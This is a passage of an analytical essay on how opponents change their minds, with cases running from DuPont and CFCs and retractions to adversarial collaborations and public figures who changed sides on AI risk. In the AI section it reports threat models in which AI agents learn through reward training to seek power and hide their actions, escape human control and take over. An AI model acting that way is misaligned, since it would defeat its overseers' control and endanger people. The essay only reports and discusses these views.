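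DuPont's promise did not say who would judge whether CFCs threatened health, what evidence would count or when anyone would check, so for thirteen years the company could decide for itself that the condition had not been met. The promise was still useful, because it let DuPont present its reversal as keeping its word. If DuPont had named a panel and a threshold for ozone loss in 1975, it would have had a much harder time refusing after the Antarctic findings.

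### Correction without an accusation

Readers often take a retraction as a sign of fraud, but Annette Flanagin of the JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, told an interviewer that about 20% of retractions result from major error and not misconduct, according to Le Veilleur. Her journals therefore began to retract and replace some papers. Together with the guidance for medical editors in ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control*, her account gives three procedures:

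1. If there are errors throughout a paper but its conclusions still hold, the journal publishes a correction.
2. If an honest error, such as a miscalculation, substantially changes the results or conclusions, the journal can retract the paper and publish a corrected version in its place.
3. If an investigation confirms misconduct, the journal retracts the paper.

In 2016 *JAMA Internal Medicine* used the second procedure for a study of cardiac rehabilitation, which helps patients recover from heart disease. Retraction Watch's *Authors retract (and replace) cardiac rehab study in JAMA journal* (2016) quotes the researchers' apology for the errors and the confusion they caused. The journal replaced the article and added two marked-up copies, one highlighting the original errors and the other the corrections. Readers could see what had gone wrong, and the researchers still had a published paper.

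Retracting and replacing a paper can still be painful. A Retraction Watch headline about another replaced JAMA paper quotes "a gut-wrenching experience". The procedure also keeps the word "retract", and it isn't clear whether authors avoid the loss of citations that often follows an ordinary retraction.

It also covers only a narrow range of mistakes. It was designed for mistakes like Julia Strand's programming error, and is less clearly suited to a case like that of Simine Vazire, who admitted picking the results that best fitted her story. Someone who has lost faith in a whole theory may have no corrected version to publish. Campaigners are in an even harder position, because no editor can certify that their mistake was honest.

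### A bet that changed nobody's mind

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, thought that a growing population would make resources scarcer. The economist Julian Simon thought that people would find substitutes and better methods. In 1980 they agreed on a test, which The San Diego Union-Tribune describes:

1. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and made an imaginary purchase of $200 worth of each.
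2. After ten years, the two sides would price the same quantities again, adjusting for inflation.
3. If the total had risen above $1,000, Simon would pay the difference. If it had fallen, Ehrlich's side would pay.

The world's population grew by 800 million over the decade, but the metals became much cheaper. In October 1990 Simon received a cheque from Ehrlich for $576.07, with no note, according to NPR (2014).

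Ehrlich paid but didn't change his mind. Econlib (2008) quotes him and his wife Anne as writing that bets are "a poor way to settle disputes about the human future". At about the same time, a climate sceptic named Ellsaesser also kept his view after losing $100 to the climate scientist James Hansen when 1990 set temperature records. Meadows quotes Ellsaesser as saying, "I think he lucked out. It doesn't change my opinion of what's going on."

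People can sometimes lose a bet and reasonably keep most of their confidence. Suppose Ehrlich was 90% sure that population growth would cause serious scarcity. Suppose he also thought the metals had a 40% chance of getting cheaper even if he was right, because of recessions or new mines, and an 80% chance if he was wrong. He would have expected to win 56% of the time, so the bet was worth taking. After losing, he should still have been 82% sure, so the loss would have given him reason to be a little less confident but not to change sides.

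The price of metals was therefore a poor crux, and the proposed rematch had the same problem. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon $1,000 bets on a list of trends, including whether the atmosphere would contain more carbon dioxide in 2004 than in 1994 (partial list in Econlib, 2008). Simon declined, partly because he preferred direct measures of human welfare. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* points out that Simon should have expected to lose these bets even if his view of the world was right.

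The Ehrlichs also said they had hoped that betting would lead Simon to retract his claims, give money to environmental charities or show the public that he wouldn't back up his rhetoric. None of these aims involved finding out whether the Ehrlichs themselves were mistaken. The historian Paul Sabin told NPR that the first bet may have done harm by helping to frame environmental debates as a choice between certain catastrophe and a wonderful future.

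A bet would give people a better way out if each side wrote down beforehand how much the result would change its confidence in its position. When Ehrlich and Simon made their bet, they agreed only on who would pay under each outcome.

### What the cases have in common

Four features seem to help: a date for reconsidering, a neutral judge, reversible steps, and somewhere to go next. None of the cases clearly had all four.

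| | Date | Neutral judge | Reversible steps | Somewhere to go next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Early 1975 for the first review | Not at Asilomar; later a committee with some outsiders | Yes | Back to research, with precautions |
| DuPont | None | An outside panel, though DuPont decided what its findings required | Unclear | Selling substitutes |
| Retraction with replacement | None | The journal's editors | Further corrections | A corrected paper |
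| Simon–Ehrlich wager | 1990 | Market prices | No | Nowhere |

The wager had the clearest date and the most neutral judge, yet nobody changed sides. In the other three cases, people or companies could carry on with their work after changing sides. This suggests that being able to carry on matters more than a strict test, but four cases can't establish that because they differ in too many other ways, including how much money was at stake and how clear the evidence became. DuPont's reversal was a company decision and doesn't show that anyone who worked there had changed their mind.

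Little research systematically compares these ways out. Grace studied Asilomar in detail, but as a single case. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) compare the first NIH guidelines with later episodes, such as a halt in American funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. They conclude that scientists can regulate themselves, although the recent episodes seem to suggest otherwise.

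The famous cases are also mostly ones in which somebody changed course. Berg and Singer mention strict regulations that stayed in force after people knew the risk was minimal, but fewer historians study such cases. A proper test would compare many temporary halts, some with a review procedure and some without, to see how often their supporters changed position when the evidence went against them.

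## Do shared projects change minds?

Opponents can also work on something together. The best-known experiment on what this does to hostile groups took place in the summer of 1954, when the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran a camp for 22 boys, aged about eleven, at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. It had three stages:

1. For about a week, two groups of boys, the Rattlers and the Eagles, lived apart.
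2. The groups competed in a tournament for prizes such as pocket knives. They traded insults, burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins.
3. Staff brought the groups together. Shared meals only led to food fights, so staff set up problems that neither group could solve alone. The boys had to restore the camp's water supply, pool their money to hire a film and pull a truck that wouldn't start.

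After several such tasks the hostility faded. Eagles made up about 6% of the friends the Rattlers named at the end of the tournament, and about 36% by the end of the camp.

The psychologist Gina Perry went through Sherif's archives for her book *The Lost Boys* (2018), which describes a similar experiment he tried in New York state in 1953. Those boys had got to know each other before the staff split them into groups. They stayed friendly even when the staff secretly damaged their belongings to start a fight, and they began to suspect the adults. Sherif abandoned the experiment and wrote little about it. Perry argues that the staff also encouraged the conflict in Oklahoma.

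Her findings weaken the idea that competition naturally turns groups into enemies more than the idea that shared tasks reconcile them, but the evidence for reconciliation is also thin. There was only one pair of groups, the tournament had ended, and there was no comparison camp to show what more time together would have done on its own. The boys also had no beliefs to give up beyond a low opinion of the other cabin. Scientists who disagree about a theory have more to give up, and some of them have also tried working together.

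### How an adversarial collaboration works

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design and run a study together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a 2022 lecture, offered it as an alternative to "angry science", in which critics attack the weakest argument in a caricature of their opponent's position and nobody concedes anything. A typical project has five steps:

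1. State the disagreement. Opponents often use the same word for different things, so they start by defining their terms.
2. Agree on a test. Each side has to accept the method before seeing any results. This can be difficult, as Bowes and colleagues found when they could agree on only one of 44 measures of rigidity.
3. Fix the predictions. Each side registers what it expects on a public website, so nobody can misremember it later.
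4. Appoint a neutral party. This person keeps records and settles arguments, and in some projects neutral laboratories also collect the data.
5. Publish together. If the sides still disagree about what the results mean, each writes its own interpretation.

### Disputes about method

The earliest well-known example is *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists*, by Latham, Erez and Locke (1988). Miriam Erez had found that people performed better when they helped to set their own goals. Gary Latham had found that goals assigned by someone else worked just as well. Edwin Locke, who was on good terms with both, helped them list every difference between their procedures, and they ran joint experiments to test the differences most likely to explain their conflicting results.

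The main difference was in how the experimenters assigned the goals. Erez's experimenters had announced them curtly, while Latham's had given reasons and encouragement. Assigned goals worked about as well as jointly set ones when the experimenter explained them, but worse when the experimenter didn't. Both researchers had reported real results, so neither had to disown any data.

Kahneman's collaboration with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig ended less neatly. They disagreed about why many people, after reading a description of a woman called Linda, judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were making a logical error, while Hertwig thought they were mostly reading the words differently than the researchers intended.

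Kahneman and his opponent ran three experiments, published in 2001, with Barbara Mellers, whom both trusted, as arbiter. The two men still disagreed afterward, so each wrote his own discussion of the results. Kahneman recalled that the work was sometimes unpleasant because both wanted to win, but that they had been on cordial terms since.

### Does money make people happier?

A later project with Mellers as arbiter came much closer to settling its dispute. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it kept rising past that point. He had prompted 33,391 working adults to rate how they felt, on their phones and usually several times a day.

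In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) looked for the levelling off in Killingsworth's data and found it only among the unhappiest 15% to 20% of people at each income. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the line relating happiness to the logarithm of income was less than a fifth as steep above $100,000 as below it. At the 30th percentile, the line was almost as steep above $100,000 as below it, and among the happiest people it was steeper above.

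They also worked out how each side had gone wrong. Kahneman and Deaton had relied on yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had smiled a lot the day before. Most people with high incomes gave the happiest possible answers, so the questions could identify unhappy people but not show how happy the others were. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, which hid the unhappy minority.

Kahneman therefore publicly gave up a well-known claim, that happiness stops rising for people in general, and kept a narrower one. This is about as close as anyone in these projects came to changing sides. It probably helped that Killingsworth had also missed something, and that both original data sets turned out to be sound. Deaton took no part, and the paper includes a note that readers should not assume he agrees.

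The agreement did not make the conclusions correct. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object to the claim that the unhappy group's suffering diminishes as income rises. The data compare different people at different incomes, so they don't show what would happen to an unhappy person who got a raise. Opponents are good at finding each other's mistakes but have less reason to question an assumption they share.

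### Two theories of consciousness

The largest of these projects began in 2018 and tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters locate this mainly towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part in this.

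Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed on what would count as passing or failing. Neutral teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Some participants were patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

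| What the researchers looked for | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of what the person was seeing | Strongest at the back | Present in the prefrontal cortex | Strong at the back; the prefrontal cortex showed the type of picture but little else |
| Activity while the picture stayed on screen | Lasting activity at the back | A burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared and another when it vanished | Lasting activity at the back, though not for which way a face was turned; a prefrontal burst only at the start |
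| Synchronised activity between regions | Lasting, within the back | Brief, between the back and the prefrontal cortex | Not lasting; brief links to the prefrontal cortex on one measure but not on the one agreed in advance |

The missing second burst was the most serious problem for workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex recorded the predicted pattern. Ten electrodes elsewhere did, so the method could detect it. The most serious problem for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony, but that evidence was weaker because only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas.

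Neither camp gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasised how much information they had found at the back of the brain, and supporters of workspace theory emphasised the signals in the prefrontal cortex. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that the workspace camp has published its own interpretation of the data. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen that each camp could keep its central idea and change where in the brain it expects to find consciousness, since the experiment tested that location.

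The project did not calm the wider field either. The New York Times (2025) reported that it became subject to the same "sharp-elbowed conflicts" its organisers had hoped to avoid. In 2023, after the team presented its first results, more than 100 researchers, most of whom had played no part in the experiment, signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. But the rivals inside the project have kept working together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a joint plan by supporters of both theories to test them in monkeys and mice.

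### What happened to views during a long project?

A single experiment may be too little to shift a theory that someone has held for decades. Cowan, Belletier and colleagues (2020), in *How do scientific views change?*, describe a collaboration that lasted several years. Three laboratories disagreed about working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once:

- The multicomponent theory says that separate systems in the brain handle separate kinds of task.
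- The time-based theory says that memories fade unless attention keeps refreshing them.
- The embedded-processes theory says that attention can hold only about three items at a time.

Participants saw a few letters, checked simple sums for ten seconds, and then tried to recall the letters. The researchers first adjusted the difficulty of each task until a person got about 80% right when doing it alone, then tested whether people did worse when they did both. A second experiment compared adults aged 18 to 81.

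| Question | Multicomponent | Time-based | Embedded-processes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the sums impair memory for letters? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do the letters impair the sums? | No | Yes | Yes | Little or not at all |
| Does the cost of combining tasks grow with age? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Are older people worse at putting one task first? | No | No | Yes | No |

Each theory got two of the four answers right. Cowan and colleagues write that their differences "remain rather entrenched", but that each camp adjusted its theory slightly to fit the new data, which brought their predictions closer together. They had all agreed to the method, so nobody could dismiss an awkward result as bad science. They suspect that any one of the laboratories, working alone, would have presented the same data as more favorable to its own theory.

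This is the participants' own account, and they did not measure anyone's confidence before and after. Later writing from the multicomponent camp suggests that its views moved little, if at all. Logie, a leading multicomponent theorist who took part, argues in the 2023 lecture *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* that some of the rival theories may be answering different questions and need not be incompatible. In *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, other supporters of the theory praise the collaboration for making researchers study each other's models in depth, and conclude that most rival accounts share the multicomponent model's core features.

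### Do the opponents ever convert?

Kahneman said that shared projects hardly ever change minds. "People simply don't change their minds about anything that matters," he said in his lecture. According to Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*, when the organisers of the consciousness project asked for his advice, he told them not to expect the results to change anyone's mind, even if one theory clearly won.

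Daniel Kahneman had first noticed the problem about forty years earlier, while working with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect, so he designed an experiment, and she agreed that the result he predicted would contradict her theory. He got that result, but within minutes she had found a way to explain it. The same thing happened with his next experiment. When she designed a test of his theory and the theory failed, he explained that away too.

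His explanation is that people reason forwards before an experiment and backwards after it. Beforehand, they ask what their theory implies and can't see how it could produce the result their opponent expects, so they accept the test. Once they know the result, they only have to find one extra assumption that would connect it to the theory, which is much easier and which they can do in good faith.

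Kahneman, Hertwig and Mellers allowed in their rules for excuses made after a result is known. Both sides had to accept beforehand that the first experiment would be inconclusive, and each could then propose one more. A side that explained away the first result could then test its explanation as a prediction in the next experiment.

Kahneman's claim is too broad if it covers specific findings. He withdrew a chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* when other researchers discredited many of the experiments it described, such as one suggesting that thinking about old age makes people walk more slowly. But he added that losing this evidence had not changed any of his important opinions about how the mind works. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study, who lowered their confidence so readily, were also judging specific findings.

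The best survey of participants supports a similar distinction. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 researchers who had worked on 13 projects. About 34% said they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side. Five complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough.

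The 29 respondents probably weren't all right about who had done better. Two-thirds of the 87 people sent the survey did not take part, and those who came off worse may have been less willing to answer. Respondents may also have read the results in a biased way, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The collaborations may also deserve less blame than they seem to. One arbiter said that nobody had entirely changed their mind, but that the results so far hadn't given them reason to, because they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated.

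Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied to the survey, so its results leave out these failures. Even in this favourable sample, more people said they understood the problem slightly better than said they had changed their position. The two camps in a later project on forecasting AI risk also ended with very different views.

### Adding an AI assistant

In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues addressed a dispute about why people overestimate how many faces in a display belong to an ethnic minority, and whether they do so more when that group is also a minority where they live. The researchers used large language models to extract each camp's claims from the published debate, identify the central disagreements and propose experiments. They then refined these designs and ran two experiments.

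People exaggerated the share of minority faces, and they exaggerated it more when the group was a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses.

Confidence can converge without anyone changing sides. If one camp moves from 90% to 70% and the other from 10% to 30%, the gap between them halves but they still disagree. The project also had no comparison group that worked without AI, so the experiments alone may explain the convergence. The models are more likely to help opponents work out what they disagree about, which takes up much of their time. Both sides may find it easier to accept a summary from a program than one written by the other side.

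### The Great Bear Rainforest

Opponents can also cooperate without testing any belief. In the 1990s, Greenpeace and other environmental groups blockaded logging roads in the Great Bear Rainforest, which covers about 6.4 million hectares of the coast of British Columbia, Canada. They then persuaded large customers abroad to stop buying wood from old forests. The logging companies began to lose sales, but they kept cutting down trees the campaigners wanted to save.

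Around 2000, several companies and environmental groups agreed to a truce. The companies stopped logging in many of the untouched valleys, and the groups suspended their campaign against the companies' products. They set up the Joint Solutions Project to work out proposals together, and helped pay for an independent team of scientists and local experts to study the forest. The provincial government and the First Nations, the indigenous peoples whose territories include the forest, negotiated the decisions that followed. Under the final agreement in 2016, about 85% of the forest is closed to logging, and companies can log the rest under stricter rules.

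The companies still wanted to sell timber, and the campaigners still wanted to protect old forests. Neither side had to say that the other had been right. Some environmentalists outside the talks thought the deal was too weak. Allies of both Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein also objected when the two men spent six or seven years writing a paper together. Klein admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. They became close friends and agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition, but they kept their different outlooks.

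### When does a stalemate lead to a deal?

Political scientists have a theory that fits the forest case well. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework from the late 1980s to explain how policy changes over a decade or more. They describe a policy dispute as a contest between coalitions of officials, campaigners, companies and researchers, and divide each coalition's beliefs into three layers:

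- Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how much nature matters compared with jobs.
- Policy core beliefs are positions on the dispute itself, such as whether companies should log old forests.
- Secondary beliefs concern details, such as how wide a strip of trees to leave beside a river.

New evidence often changes secondary beliefs, but seldom the policy core and almost never the deep core. On this theory, opponents are therefore unlikely to end a dispute by persuading each other. They may still negotiate if they reach a stalemate that neither side can bear and neither sees another way to win, such as a court case or an election.

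Both conditions matter. In British Columbia, the boycott hurt the companies and continued logging hurt the campaigners. When a town votes to fluoridate its water, only the losing side is unhappy, so the winners have no reason to negotiate, and the losers may hope to reverse the decision at the next vote. But the theory is easier to apply in hindsight, because the clearest sign that a stalemate hurt both sides is that they started talking.

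Sabatier and his colleagues also found that people in these disputes tend to overestimate how powerful and malicious their opponents are. Working together gives them a chance to correct this. They may learn that a logging executive worries about his town, or that a campaigner will keep a promise, without changing their minds about logging.

### What can opponents expect from working together?

Joint projects seem most reliable at narrowing claims. Kahneman narrowed his claim about income from everyone to the unhappiest fifth of people, and Erez and Latham learned which kind of assigned goal each had been studying. Such errors are easiest to find when the dispute is about a measurement or a procedure. A joint study of hip fractures could narrow the fluoridation dispute in the same way, but it would leave the sides just as divided over whether to treat a whole population through its water.

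The evidence that these projects reduce hostility is encouraging but weaker. Kahneman said he and his opponents had always ended up on friendlier terms than they started. Most researchers in Isch and colleagues' survey reported little or no conflict, and 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, though nine of those had reservations. But people choose whether to join, and those who expect to hate their opponents presumably decline. The open letter about consciousness also suggests that any goodwill may not extend far beyond the participants.

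Joint projects rarely change the participants' minds, but they may have more influence on people who are watching. Kahneman pointed out that the researchers behind the discredited walking experiments never conceded, yet everyone in the field came to know that a graduate student shouldn't stake a career on that kind of study. Results that both sides helped produce are especially useful to someone who hasn't taken a side, because neither camp can easily say the other rigged the test.

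## Who has changed sides on AI risk, and what reasons do they give?

Several well-known people have publicly changed their positions on the dangers of AI, and most explained why within a year or two, much sooner than Colquhoun did. They moved in different directions because the dispute has more than two sides.

### Five factions

As of late 2026, the people who argue about AI in public fall roughly into five factions:

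- Loss of control: AI systems will become more capable than people, and may then escape human control and kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of this above 10% within a decade, according to Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*.
- Faster development: the benefits of AI are so large that delay would do more harm than good. The venture capital firm a16z calls developing AI "a moral obligation", and Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, expects "the most magical age in human history".
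- Present harms: talk of hypothetical disasters distracts people from the damage AI already does, as Walraven (2026), in *Doemdenkbeelden domineren niet zomaar AI-debat*, argues.
- Gradual change: AI will improve step by step, and people can deal with its risks as they come up. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that people should concentrate on risks that are near and obvious.
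- Hype: AI is much less capable than its makers say, and the investment bubble will burst. The Dutch historian Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, quotes the analyst Ed Zitron, who in 2024 called generative AI "a dead-end technology that has peaked".

These factions overlap a good deal. People who fear losing control and people who want faster development both expect AI to become extremely powerful, which the hype faction denies. Marcus says AI is already doing harm and superintelligence will presumably arrive one day, but he thinks the extinction scenarios are absurd. On the left, Futrelle urges both fear and aggressive regulation in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026). In *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, Nolan accuses Anthropic of stealing his book to train its models, but says his anger at its chief executive is separate from the question of what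 to fear.

Estimates of the risk also vary widely within the loss-of-control faction. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists figures from 2% to more than 90%, so someone could change their estimate a lot without leaving the faction.

### Holden Karnofsky

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded, would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that warned about AI. The institute expected an advanced AI to act on the world in pursuit of a goal, and feared that a slightly wrong goal would lead to disaster. Karnofsky replied that software needn't act. Google Maps, for example, finds a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. He called such a program a tool, and a program that acts on its own conclusions an agent. He thought that advanced AI would probably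 work as a tool, and that the institute had never explained why it expected an agent.

He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if the institute built an agent with a carefully checked goal. He also told readers what kinds of argument and achievement could change his mind.

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he later explained in detail what did change his mind. He had doubted the institute's views mainly because hardly any experts endorsed them, and he assumed that computer scientists had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to make. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He found that many of their colleagues had no particular counterargument and were uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious.

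Then the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as the institute. Karnofsky would have expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but Stuart Russell, a leading researcher, agreed that there was a problem. The critics Karnofsky read didn't convince him, and none of them used his own distinction between tools and agents. Reports from a conference in early 2015 finally persuaded him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

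In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) says that he went from sceptic to advocate on AI risk, and that this was a major reason why the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder he helped to run, began working on it. He lost little by changing sides, and he came to see effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, as his organisation's natural "peer group".

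Karnofsky had mostly learned about the experts rather than about AI. Their silence would have been good evidence against the institute if they had considered and rejected its argument. But he found that most of them had never considered it, so their silence was very weak evidence either way, and he had to judge the argument for himself. He has since joined Anthropic. Wiblin reports that Karnofsky sees a roughly 50% chance of things going well even if humanity remains reckless.

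### Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton

Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In August 2023 Bengio described how he had become alarmed in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

He had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of superhuman AI. He understood the argument "intellectually", but he still believed that AI research was good for the world, and he went on "looking the other way" because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries off. He thought that nobody could design safety measures for machines that nobody yet knew how to build, and that society would benefit long before the danger arrived.

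When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, apparently without a fundamental change in design. He had spent two years working on a method that might close the remaining gap, and he became 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He started reading about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

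Bengio admits he was "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore how people could misuse his work. He found the change painful because it meant asking whether his career had been good for the world, and he suspects many colleagues avoid the question for that reason. The BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he denies telling them that.

Hinton changed his mind in the same months. According to MIT Sloan, he had long thought that computer models were weaker than the human brain. In May 2023, Fortune quoted him as saying "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Bengio relays one of his reasons, which is that machines using the same principles of thought as people would soon surpass them, because digital systems can copy what they have learned to one another at enormous speed, while human speech carries only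 about 39 bits a second. TIME reported that Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers and his regrets. In September 2026 he called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

In January 2026, Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of research at LawZero, his nonprofit. LawZero is trying to build a "Scientist AI" that makes honest predictions about the world and has no goals of its own. Karnofsky had a similar tool in mind in 2012, but he expected developers to build tools by default, whereas Bengio thinks companies are investing heavily in agents and that somebody has to build the alternative on purpose.

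Bengio has become more optimistic, but he has not changed sides again. He still thinks the systems companies are building could cause a catastrophe, and in October 2026 he urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies.

### Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo

Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people want, is a borderline case. Semafor describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In a post about the appointment, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He reasons as follows:

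1. AI may soon do all the work of AI researchers. OpenAI thinks this could happen within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take anything from several months to several years.
2. Automated researchers would produce better automated researchers. Within six months, AI algorithms could improve more than they have in nearly a decade.
3. Companies train agents to collect as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. Recent incidents suggest to him that this danger is more than theoretical.
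4. If people build superintelligent systems without solving this problem, they will permanently lose control of them, and most people could die.

He puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. That implies about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he expects the danger to grow. In 2023 he had already given a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which most humans died, according to Fortune (2023). That estimate had no deadline. He has not changed sides, but he now expects a similar danger much sooner.

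Christiano's allies objected less to his forecast than to his new affiliation. In the comments, one researcher said he had resigned from Constellation, an AI safety group on which he thought Christiano had been the biggest influence. He wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave in "low-integrity ways". Others asked why Christiano had never mentioned the non-disparagement agreement he signed when he left OpenAI in 2021. Christiano answered at length, and the critic who had relayed the question found the reply fairly reasonable. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, called him "an independent voice".

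Daniel Kokotajlo has also changed his dates without changing sides. In 2021 he forecast that within five years AI agents would use the internet and carry out tasks unaided, and that chatbots would have hundreds of millions of regular users. He then led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and kills most of humanity in 2030. Bregman wrote in November 2026 that the world was running five months ahead of this scenario. Kokotajlo's revisions, whether earlier or later, change how long he thinks people have to prepare, but he still thinks superhuman AI is coming soon and could be catastrophic.

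### Two former sceptics

Bregman says that for years he agreed with critics who called AI a con. He laughed when ChatGPT couldn't count the letters in "strawberry", and he thought young people working on the danger of rogue AI were wasting their talent. He changed his mind partly because AI kept doing what the sceptics had said it couldn't. In 2026, for example, OpenAI published more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. He then checked the sceptics' forecasts, and their record also persuaded him. The engineer Dan Luu had gone through 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one wrong, while Kokotajlo's had held up well.

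An outsider who can't judge the technical arguments has good reason to look at track records. But Bregman compared one of the least successful sceptics with one of the most successful forecasters on the other side, which exaggerates the difference between the groups. The forecasts that came true were also about what AI would be able to do. They are much weaker evidence about whether it will kill people, the question on which Marcus and LeCun disagree with Kokotajlo.

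Bregman is not a typical convert either, since he describes himself as a listener, not a spokesman for the sceptics. He was already campaigning against AI on other grounds. In his earlier BBC Reith Lectures, reprinted in part in the Otago Daily Times as *Tempering the power of the machine*, he hoped for a mass movement against the AI arms race and cited polls in which people expected AI to damage health, jobs and democracy. He seems to have added the fear of losing control to an existing concern about social harm. Foster (2026) mocked him in a reply, *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, for predicting Armageddon and then telling people to call their representatives.

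In *Rethinking AI*, Sarah Constantin withdrew the argument she had published in April 2023 as "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer". It rested mainly on the claim that current methods would never produce real intelligence. She had also assumed that anyone who tried a different method would ruin their career and find no funding. Investors then put $675 million into one robotics company, and a leading researcher founded a company to build general AI. Constantin concluded that she had been "wrong about how the tech industry works", and that with enough money at stake somebody would build fully intelligent machines.

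She said she had no solid opinion on what would happen once those machines existed, that her sympathies were still mostly with developers, and that she still wasn't worried "on an emotional level". Bengio was similar in 2019, when he could follow the argument but felt no alarm.

### People who became less worried

Matthew Barnett came to favour faster AI development. In 2023 he described a scenario in which people gradually hand control to AI systems whose values then drift, and he called it fairly likely and very bad. He later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. He says his views have changed, but by less than his critics think. He still objects to AI systems seizing power by force, but thinks a peaceful and lawful transfer of power to them would probably be good.

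*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* gives several reasons for optimism about AI risk. GPT-4 behaved ethically, and Barnett thinks the simplest explanation is that its training worked. He also argues that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, so people should be able to supervise an AI slightly smarter than themselves and then use it to help supervise the next. One critic replied that when researchers tried a chain like this on the kind of training used for ChatGPT, it didn't help.

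Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, also considers the harm from delay. He estimates that a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths that faster medical progress might have prevented, or about 100 million for each year. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, which would save 800 million of the eight billion people alive on average, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, which would save 80 million. He leaves out the far future because he thinks nobody can predict it.

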